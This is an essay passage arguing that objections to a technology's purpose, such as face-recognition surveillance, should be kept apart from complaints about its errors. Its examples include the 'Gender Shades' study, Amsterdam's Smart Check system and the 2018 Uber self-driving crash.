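People who object to a machine on principle often argue from its errors, because errors are easier to prove. They can then lose the argument when engineers fix the errors. "Gender Shades", a 2018 paper, found that commercial programs that guess people's sex from photographs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women, compared with less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Critics of face recognition often cited the finding, and within about a year the companies had improved their products considerably. The improvements resolved much of the objection to unequal errors. They did not address the objection to police identifying everyone in a crowd, and more accurate software would make such surveillance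 more effective.

Confusing objections to a system's purpose with doubts about its reliability wastes developers' time. Another year of work on Smart Check might have satisfied Amsterdam's alderman, but not Hans de Zwart, who rejected the idea behind it. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic kept its doubts about reliability separate from its objection to surveillance.

The opposite mistake is to treat an ordinary fault as a deep problem about machines. If an army explains a wrongful strike by saying that nobody can be responsible for what a learning machine does, it avoids explaining why nobody tested the weapon in a town. In the 2010s, philosophers and psychologists debated whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. The 2018 crash in which an Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona involved no such choice. Investigators found that the car's designers had not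 allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
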